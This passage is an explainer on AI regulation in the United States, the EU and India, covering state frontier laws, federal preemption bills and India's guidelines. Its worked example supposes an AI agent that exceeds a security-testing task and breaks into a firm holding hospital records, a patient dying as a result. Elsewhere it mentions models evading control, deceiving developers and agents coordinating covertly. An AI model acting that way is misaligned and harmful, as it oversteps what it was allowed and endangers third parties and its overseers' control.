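The fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, and a negligible share for Google. The state laws probably have more effect by forcing companies to put their safety practices in writing, where journalists, investors and courts can hold them to what they wrote. They have also given Congress a model. Bullock found some passages of S.B. 53 almost word for word in a federal draft, which helps explain why *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law matter well beyond the state.

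States have introduced hundreds of other AI bills, many about particular uses. California's A.B. 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and its S.B. 942 deals with watermarks on AI-generated content. In Connecticut, employers who notify the state of mass layoffs must disclose whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI.

### Preemption, from the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

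Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state regulation of AI in 2025, through a provision in a large budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The moratorium offered little to people worried about AI, because it would have blocked state laws and put almost nothing in their place.

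The next serious attempt offered federal rules in return. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its duties for frontier developers closely followed the state laws but went further on audits. A large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor, known as an independent verification organisation, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. CAISI would become a regulator with $100 million a year and broad powers to write rules.

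In exchange, the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. State laws on how people use AI would have stayed in force. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office listed California's training data law and part of its watermarking law among the laws the draft would displace. The document described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized".

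The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found critics in industry, civil society and the labour movement. Some of the draft's protections were weaker than they looked. For example, an auditor could find a company's safeguards inadequate, but the draft didn't clearly require the company to improve them.

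### Should federal law override state law?

The most common argument for preemption is that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies, because developers sell the same model in every state and can't easily build a separate version for each. For frontier models, the present burden looks modest, since the three state laws have nearly identical transparency sections and compatible reporting deadlines. The Great American AI Act would have preempted these laws but left most state laws on chatbots or hiring in place, even though those vary more. The argument is more convincing about the future, because another state could pass a frontier law that conflicts with the first three.

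Bullock makes a better case for federal action, based on what each level of government can do. AI could create grave national security problems within a few years, and only the federal government has the expertise, money and constitutional authority to deal with them. It can't build a competent regulator in a few months, so it should start now. The Commerce Department, which has decades of experience writing complex rules, could set minimum standards for safety frameworks, license auditors and forbid conflicts of interest, all of which Illinois would struggle to do.

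This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but Congress could create a federal regulator and leave state laws in force. A capable department also needs leaders who want to do the job, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Bullock concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good as written, even though he considered its federal rules the best yet proposed.

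A third, political argument is that without preemption, the federal duties might have had no Republican sponsor. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock would accept a direct swap, in which federal audits, transparency and incident reports replaced the equivalent state laws and nothing else. The draft's wording probably went further. No earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent to follow. The draft also defined development to include almost everything a developer does to a model before release, such as choosing what to train it for. A state could probably still require a warning label on a children's chatbot, but a court might strike down a law that required the company to train the chatbot differently.

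Opponents also object in principle to overriding state laws. Brad Carson, the president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", and that states had protected families while Congress stalled. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* similarly objected that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. Defenders could answer that the freeze would end after three years and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards in the meantime. But three years is a long time in this field; in December 2023, neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the three state frontier laws had been enacted.

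Preemption would also end a useful series of experiments. CSIS describes the states as test beds, where the most burdensome proposals failed and more moderate ones became law, giving Congress a tested template. Illinois is now trying mandatory audits, which should show whether auditors paid by AI companies find problems. A federal law that replaced the state laws could still be worth having, provided its duties were at least as strict and already in force when the state laws ended. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, asked Congress in July for this kind of sequence, to avoid a gap between the old rules and the new ones.

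### From the FRONTIER Act to the SAFE AI Act

That request concerned the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It kept the sections of their draft on frontier models, narrowed the preemption and created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. It also sorted developers into tiers by their spending on AI development over the past three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The changes won over several critics. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still expected it to be hard to pass.

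Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also preempt state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to oppose giving up state laws in exchange for federal rules. They wanted binding federal standards that states could add to.

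Anthropic was circulating its own draft, which would preempt some state laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Anthropic called these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is today. The high threshold supports this criticism,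 because officials would have to establish that a catastrophe was imminent before acting, and such evidence may arrive late.

By early December the main proposals had moved away from preemption. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer has Obernolte's formal support, although the two are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Many conservatives also want to protect state powers,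 and Maloy welcomed the room the proposal leaves for "Utah and other states".

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No licence, and no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Who does the testing | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies |
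| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer must wait for the regulator's approval before releasing a product, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays the release. If the government had only a power to block, the release would go ahead unless officials found a problem in time. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, developers would face a smaller change than the word "licensing" suggests, and they would gain a published procedure in place of sudden directives.

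Independent testers spare the government from hiring hundreds of specialists, but someone must check that they stay independent of the companies they test. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest. They would also see models that a company uses only internally, because the SAFE AI Act requires tests before internal deployment as well as before release. But a government evaluation team is difficult to staff, as the EU's AI Office has already found.

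The SAFE AI Act also goes the furthest of the three on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers while trying to complete a harmless task, ordinary negligence law would normally require the victim to prove that the developer had been careless, which is difficult without the developer's records. Liability for unintended actions would shift more of the risk to the developer, which is best placed to prevent the break-in.

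The SAFE AI Act also stands out because it would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight over AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which means the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

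### A new Congress in January 2027

Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections and take over in January. Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed will expire, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democratic sponsors will be in a stronger position, because the majority chairs the committees and decides which bills get a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and in line to lead it, has already published six principles for an AI law in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). A broad freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously under Republican control, now looks even less likely.

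Passing a strong federal law will still be hard. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. On the day he signed the September accord, Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Democrats will need Republican votes and probably the president's signature, and preemption is the concession the White House has asked for most consistently. A narrow version could return as part of a deal. Meanwhile, states will keep adding rules, and New York's RAISE Act will already be in force when the new Congress begins work.

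## What kind of AI regulation has India chosen, and why?

India has no AI-specific law. In November 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which makes most of the country's AI policy, published guidelines that ask companies to follow seven principles. The guidelines leave enforcement to existing laws and regulators. Some of those laws are strict, especially for online platforms and financial firms. Since June 2026, ministers and officials have said that India probably needs an AI law.

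### The guidelines of November 2025

A committee appointed by the ministry drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The committee adapted the seven principles, or "sutras", in the guidelines from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. The principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

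The third principle, the distinctive one, gives responsible innovation priority over caution, but only "all other things being equal", so on a literal reading it only decides between otherwise equal options. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, went further in remarks reported by Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*: "Whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation." He contrasted this with Europe's preference for laws and regulators.

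The committee grouped its recommendations under six pillars. Two of them, infrastructure and capacity building, aim to spread AI, for example through cheap computing power for start-ups and training for officials. Policy and regulation, risk mitigation, and accountability deal with harm, and the sixth covers institutions. The committee wanted companies to start with voluntary safeguards, some of which regulators could later make compulsory. It also proposed graded liability, under which a company's responsibility would depend on its role, the level of risk and whether it had taken proper care.

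The committee decided that a separate AI law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks", because many of the harms were already illegal. For example, someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) or the criminal code. But the committee also found gaps, and wanted a review of laws such as India's ban on testing the sex of a foetus, which is meant to prevent sex-selective abortion. AI that analyses medical scans could be misused to determine the sex.

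The guidelines also discuss risks from much more advanced systems, including AI agents that coordinate covertly and cause "disruptive loss of control". The committee recommended monitoring standards, audit trails and human approval of critical decisions. Developers can ignore these recommendations without breaking any law.

The government's action plan begins with short-term tasks, which include setting up institutions, writing an Indian framework for assessing risk and proposing legal amendments. Common standards and a national database of AI incidents come next, according to the government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The plan leaves new laws for emerging risks to the long term, but only eight months after publishing it, the ministry announced that it would start drafting such a law.

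### Compliance built into software

Indian officials call their approach "techno-legal". Vaishnaw described it in January 2026 as a combination of legislation and home-grown technical tools (Patel, 2026, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*). The aim is to design systems that carry out legal rules automatically, leaving inspectors less to check afterwards.

India has experience with this from its digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and documents on which government and businesses build services. Its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture controls how people share their personal data. Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants to see her bank statements. A licensed intermediary asks for her consent and creates a digital record of which data the lender may receive, for what purpose and for how long.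 Her bank then sends only the data listed in the record, encrypted so that the intermediary can't read them. In October 2026 the ministry launched a handbook that applies the architecture to AI training (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026).

This works well for rules that a programmer can state exactly. The consent record can stop the lender from collecting the shopkeeper's medical files, but it can't show whether the lender's AI model treats women unfairly, and the shopkeeper may agree to anything if she needs the loan. Deepfakes are even harder to regulate this way. The drafting committee favoured watermarks and other tools for tracing AI-generated content, but acknowledged that malicious users can get round them and that tracing may threaten people's privacy.

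### What already binds

India's strictest AI rules concern synthetic images, audio and video. The ministry amended the rules under the IT Act on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later, although companies had seen a draft the previous October. The amendment covers content that looks authentic and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Services that let users create or share such content must label it prominently and take reasonable technical measures against illegal material, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer.

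Platforms have three hours to remove illegal content after an order from the government or a court, and two hours for some sensitive material, such as deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent. A platform that breaks these rules can lose its "safe harbour", which normally protects it from legal liability for what its users post. That threat is serious for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and it gives platforms a reason to delete content before checking whether it is illegal, which could remove satire along with fraud.

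It is less clear how the IT Act applies to chatbots. Its safe harbour protects "intermediaries" that pass on other people's content without modifying it, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that whether chatbots qualify depends on the service and what the AI does, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. A company that offers a chatbot in India therefore can't be sure whether it has immunity for a defamatory answer.

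Financial regulators have moved faster than the ministry. Since February 2025, firms regulated by the Securities and Exchange Board of India, such as stockbrokers, have been liable to investors for all consequences of AI outputs they rely on, even if another company sold them the software, as AZB & Partners explain. In early June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos raised fears of AI-assisted hacking, the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their weaknesses, according to Nadkarni. It also published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI that banks buy from others.

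The Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers every sector, but much of it has yet to take effect. Under the Act, organisations must get specific consent to use personal data and must report breaches quickly. Greenleaf calls it friendly to government and business, with minimal but still significant rights for citizens, in *Rules expand India’s data privacy law, but slowly*. Full compliance is required from 13 May 2027, and the ministry told start-ups in August that it would not extend the deadline, Nadkarni reports. The law's effect on AI training is unsettled. The drafting committee listed the exemption for publicly available personal data among the open questions, and how it is settled will determine how freely developers can use what Indians post online.

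| | Who must comply | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on synthetic content | Online platforms and services that create or share it | Binding since 20 February 2026 |
| Securities regulator's AI liability rules | Stock exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms | Binding since February 2025 |
| Data protection law | Organisations that handle digital personal data | Passed in 2023; fully applicable from 13 May 2027 |
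| Reserve Bank's guidance on model risk | Banks and other lenders | Draft, June 2026 |
| AI governance guidelines | Nobody; addressed to companies and regulators | Advisory |

"Hands-off" is therefore a poor description of how India treats platforms and banks. It describes the treatment of frontier model developers much better, because India does not require them to publish a safety framework, report dangerous incidents or submit to an audit.

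The government also intervenes in ways that its written rules don't show. In the summer of 2026, the ministry gave WhatsApp three days to justify a new username feature and asked it to delay the Indian launch, because officials feared that criminals would exploit the feature. Nadkarni notes that the episode led people to ask whether the government was using safe harbour to approve products before launch.

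### Three institutions without enforcement powers

The guidelines proposed a group of senior officials to coordinate AI policy, a committee of experts to advise that group and a well-resourced safety institute. The sector regulators keep their enforcement powers.

The ministry set up the first of these in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group. Its chair is Vaishnaw, also the minister for railways and broadcasting. Its members include the government's chief scientific and economic advisers, the heads of several departments and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The group can align the policies of departments that would otherwise act separately. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that officials also expect it to concentrate public funding on a few uses of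 AI in health, farming and education, and to show results within 12 to 18 months. The group will therefore both promote AI and propose limits on it.

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group on new technologies, risks and regulation. Its members come from industry and from the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering universities. Companies affected by a future law will therefore contribute to the advice behind it, but India would struggle to find enough expertise elsewhere.

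Vaishnaw calls the IndiaAI Safety Institute a "virtual network" of institutions (Zee Business, *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*). Its job is to do research, draft standards and test AI systems for safety. By late July 2026 the government was supporting 13 responsible AI projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and deepfake detection. A network can draw on many universities cheaply, and its research suits the harms Indians encounter most often. But testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities requires a permanent team and access to the model, and the guidelines give the institute no power to demand access.

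Other parts of the government have been slow. A committee on AI and copyright finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but had still not prepared it in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, in July, the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI, finding at this early stage of the case that storing ANI's articles to train AI models counted as fair dealing under copyright law.

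### Chips, domestic models and a voice abroad

India's leaders see AI mainly as a way to make a large, still fairly poor country richer. The guidelines describe economic growth, inclusion and competitiveness as the primary goal at this stage. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised in August to train 10 million young Indians in AI skills within a year. The government also wants AI to work in Indian languages and by voice, so that people who read little or no English can use it. Heavy duties on everyone who deploys AI would burden the small firms, hospitals and local offices that the government is urging to adopt it.

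A second aim is access to computing power. The state subsidises a pool of more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, and PIB gives a target of 100,000. By late July the government had approved 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects, which the whole pool could supply in about ten days. Even with all those hours on recent high-end chips, a single developer could train a model with only about 10^25 FLOP, which is around the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a tenth of California's threshold.

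India is also supporting domestic models, with 12 large and eight small language models proposed so far. These may serve Indian languages better than foreign models, but judging by the figures on computing, India will probably depend on others for the most capable systems for some time. The American directive of 12 June 2026, which cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, showed the danger of that dependence. Six days later Modi told an audience in Paris that "for India, AI means all inclusive", and called again for wider access to the technology.

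That appeal is also part of India's bid to speak for developing countries. The drafting committee suggested that India's approach could suit the Global South, where few governments can afford a large regulator or expensive computing infrastructure. But India's position is more ambiguous. In October Vaishnaw urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He considers India one of the leading AI countries, but most of the countries it hopes to represent would be left out of those talks.

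### The New Delhi summit

India used the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 to promote these aims. The organisers chose the themes of people, planet and progress and divided the agenda among seven working groups, according to Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026). One group covered safe and trusted AI, and the others covered matters such as skills, science, inclusion and economic development.

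Close to 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including China. India also won the support of the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign the Paris declaration. The New Delhi text was easy to endorse because it is voluntary and focuses on access to AI, growth and cooperation. It treats security and trustworthiness largely as conditions for people to benefit from AI, and sets no limits on dangerous models.

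The United States signed the declaration but remained opposed to international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the delegation, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was compatible with that position because it was voluntary and concerned spreading the technology.

In New Delhi, leading developers promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve their tests in more languages. The second promise has some value for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Hindi or Tamil. But it is much narrower than the promise companies made in Seoul to withhold dangerous models. Vaishnaw cited the summit's attendance, investment pledges and support for Modi's vision of human-centred AI as signs of its success, according to Digital Watch's *Press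 Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

### Critics of the "third way"

Supporters present India's approach as a third way between European regulation and the American reliance on markets. Critics answer that it leaves people harmed by AI without a remedy, and their best example is a government computer system in the state of Telangana. A widow in Hyderabad lost her family's subsidised rice because the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Thousands of other families in the state lost benefits and had to prove that they were poor. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, points out that no law required officials to explain the decision or review it.

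Pattanaik argues that nearly all of India's AI rules are aimed at private companies. Sector regulators can't fill the gap in rules for government use of AI, because no regulator oversees welfare offices the way the Reserve Bank oversees banks. In its summary of the guidelines, the government describes voluntary frameworks as legally unenforceable and acknowledges that users often lack effective ways to complain. The guidelines recommend accessible complaint procedures but don't require them, so they would not have restored the widow's rice.

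Courts have given some people a remedy by ordering platforms to remove deepfakes of actors, business figures and politicians. In August the Bombay High Court ordered the removal of fabricated material about a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and asked why victims of clearly abusive content should need to go to court. In September it had to direct the platform X to comply. Someone without a lawyer would have little chance of pursuing a case through two hearings, as the minister had to.

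Critics also object to how the ministry makes rules. On 1 March 2024 it told AI companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models, and two weeks later, after protests from industry, it dropped the requirement. Pattanaik blames the reliance on rules that a single ministry can issue and reverse without a vote in Parliament. A draft amendment from spring 2026 would increase the ministry's power by requiring platforms to follow its written advisories or risk losing their safe harbour. But it would also require officials to state the legal basis of each advisory, which addresses some of the criticism.

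Officials had a reasonable defence of their restraint. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said in Rediff's *AI Regulation* in December 2025 that he preferred to see first what existing law could do, because "we are a country with many laws." A new statute would also need people to enforce it, and the drafting committee acknowledged that India is short of regulatory capacity. The quick response to Mythos supports the case for specialised regulators, since the Reserve Bank could order banks to act within weeks without waiting for Parliament.

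### The turn towards an AI law

The government has since changed its mind about whether India needs an AI law. On 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw said there was "a requirement for a new law" because the IT Act dated from a very different world, exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* reported. On 3 July Krishnan said existing law had been adequate so far, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan*. On 9 July he announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

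Vaishnaw has not explained the change. The timing suggests that Mythos contributed, since the securities regulator, the national cybersecurity agency and the Reserve Bank had all issued warnings or instructions about AI-assisted attacks in the weeks before. Deepfakes were a concern well before that.

The contents of the law are undecided. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He still wanted a "techno-legal solution" and said that industry must take primary responsibility for tackling the risks. Neither remark suggests that the law would give people rights against government systems like the one in Telangana.

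Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper had not appeared by 6 December and that the ministry gave those developments as a reason for the delay. Waiting can also slow AI adoption, which the government puts first. In a survey by the software company Autodesk, half of Indian organisations named regulatory uncertainty as the biggest barrier to expanding their use of AI.

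## Where do the three sets of rules conflict, and where do they agree?

The United States, the European Union and India rarely give a company contradictory orders about AI. The EU, California and New York require much the same things of developers of frontier models, although the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. India requires almost nothing of these developers. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, differ more, but a company can usually satisfy them all by following the strictest. Most of the contradictions come from American security and procurement policy, and few from AI safety laws.

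### Agreement on how to govern a frontier model

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI in a study covering developments up to June 2026. Six are state measures: the laws of California, New York and Illinois, California's vetoed S.B. 1047, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the companies' Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for protection against theft of the model.

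These texts were not drafted independently, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group that wrote part of the EU code. Largely the same companies commented on every text. New York eventually adopted California's definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk almost word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). CSIS calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator", meaning what companies and other interested groups could accept.

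The rules overlap much less on duties that could delay or stop a release. The EU code requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified experts. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have made developers hold back a model that was too dangerous, but legislators removed that duty. In the EU code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* does commit companies that sign it to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

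### Disagreement on what to govern

CSIS found much less agreement on which companies, models and risks the rules should cover, and on what counts as a catastrophe. The table also includes India, which the study does not cover.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | No threshold |
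| Companies with the heaviest duties | Any provider of such a model in the EU | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | None |
| Risks to assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other large-scale risks to health, safety, rights and society | Expert help with the same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; models that evade control | Same as California | None required |
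| Definition of catastrophe | No fixed number of victims or amount of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None specific to AI; 6 hours for listed cyber incidents |
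| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency |

Illinois uses the same definitions as New York. The Future of Privacy Forum gives Illinois's reporting deadline as 72 hours, but CSIS lists it as 15 days.

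The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and, on estimates cited by CSIS, covered about six times as many models in May 2026. The estimates, by the research group Epoch AI, put three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 others between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computation they use. The state laws also count the computation used for later fine-tuning, which outsiders find hard to estimate.

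The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. If it does, the EU and the American states could cover much the same models.

The EU code and the state laws would still cover different risks. A model might help a political party manipulate millions of voters with personalised lies. The EU code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but the state laws don't cover this case because it involves no deaths, cyberattack or loss of control over the model. Signatories of the EU code must also consider risks to non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health.

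India's official description of AI risk is closer to the EU's than to California's. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. But Indian law does not require developers to assess any of these risks before releasing a model.

### Example: a frontier model and a hospital hack

Suppose a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $10 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has signed the EU code, and it releases the model worldwide in March 2027, when the RAISE Act will be in force. A month later, a customer asks an AI agent running on the model to test the security of the customer's own network. The agent goes beyond its instructions and breaks into the network of another firm, which stores patient records for hospitals in Munich, New York and Mumbai.

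| | At release | If the agent copies records but nobody is hurt | If a patient also dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full safety framework and a model report to the AI Office | Report to the AI Office within 5 days | The same report, with the death reported within 10 days |
| California | Published framework and transparency report | Probably nothing | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
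| New York | The same two documents, plus a statement of ownership | Probably nothing | Report to the new state office within 72 hours |
| India | Nothing | Possibly a report to CERT-In within 6 hours | The same |

The EU's paperwork starts well before the release. The company must notify the Commission that its model has passed the threshold, approve its safety framework at least two weeks before launch, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The company must also write a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would change that judgement.

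California and New York require less detail, and they let the company redact trade secrets and security information from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions. The company can therefore write one full framework for the AI Office and publish a shorter version on its website for the two states. Both states also require regular summaries, by default every three months, of any catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its own models. Only New York requires a statement every two years listing the company's main owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also charges a fee to fund the programme.

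The laws differ more over which incidents must be reported than over deadlines. If the agent only copies the hospital's records, the company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. In California and New York it probably has nothing to report, because a break-in that hurts no one would usually not count as a "critical safety incident" under their laws. That term covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, stolen model weights that lead to injury, loss of control that leads to injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

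If a doctor can't see a patient's allergies because of the hack and the patient dies, the company has probably lost control of a model, with fatal results. It must then tell New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this, and California within 15 days of discovering it. But neither law defines "loss of control". If a criminal ordered the attack, the company could argue that the model did what its user wanted, and that one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The EU report would be due whether or not a criminal ordered the attack.

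India's deadline comes from general cybersecurity rules. Since 2022 CERT-In has required companies to report listed types of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them, and the list includes attacks on AI systems. The rule clearly covers the firm that lost the records if it operates in India. It is less clear whether the developer must report too, since nobody attacked its own computers. India has the shortest deadline of the three jurisdictions for some AI incidents, even though it has no law on frontier models.

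The company can reuse most of what it writes. Its first report to the AI Office must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the response. California and New York require only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU then requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

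California and New York can accept reports made under equivalent federal rules, but neither state's law lets it accept reports made under EU rules. The company must therefore send nearly the same facts to each office separately while its engineers are still trying to stop the agent.

### Example: a hiring tool from Bengaluru

In early 2028, a company in Bengaluru might sell applicant-ranking software to a carmaker in Stuttgart, a retailer in Denver and a hotel chain in Mumbai. The EU's high-risk rules should be in force by then, and they require the company to complete a conformity assessment and appoint a representative in the EU before it sells to the carmaker.

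If the tool later discriminates unlawfully against German applicants, the company must report a serious incident to the German authorities within 15 days, or within two days if the infringement is widespread. Article 73 of the AI Act sets these deadlines and is separate from the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission wants this reporting system to match the OECD's international framework for AI incidents where possible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

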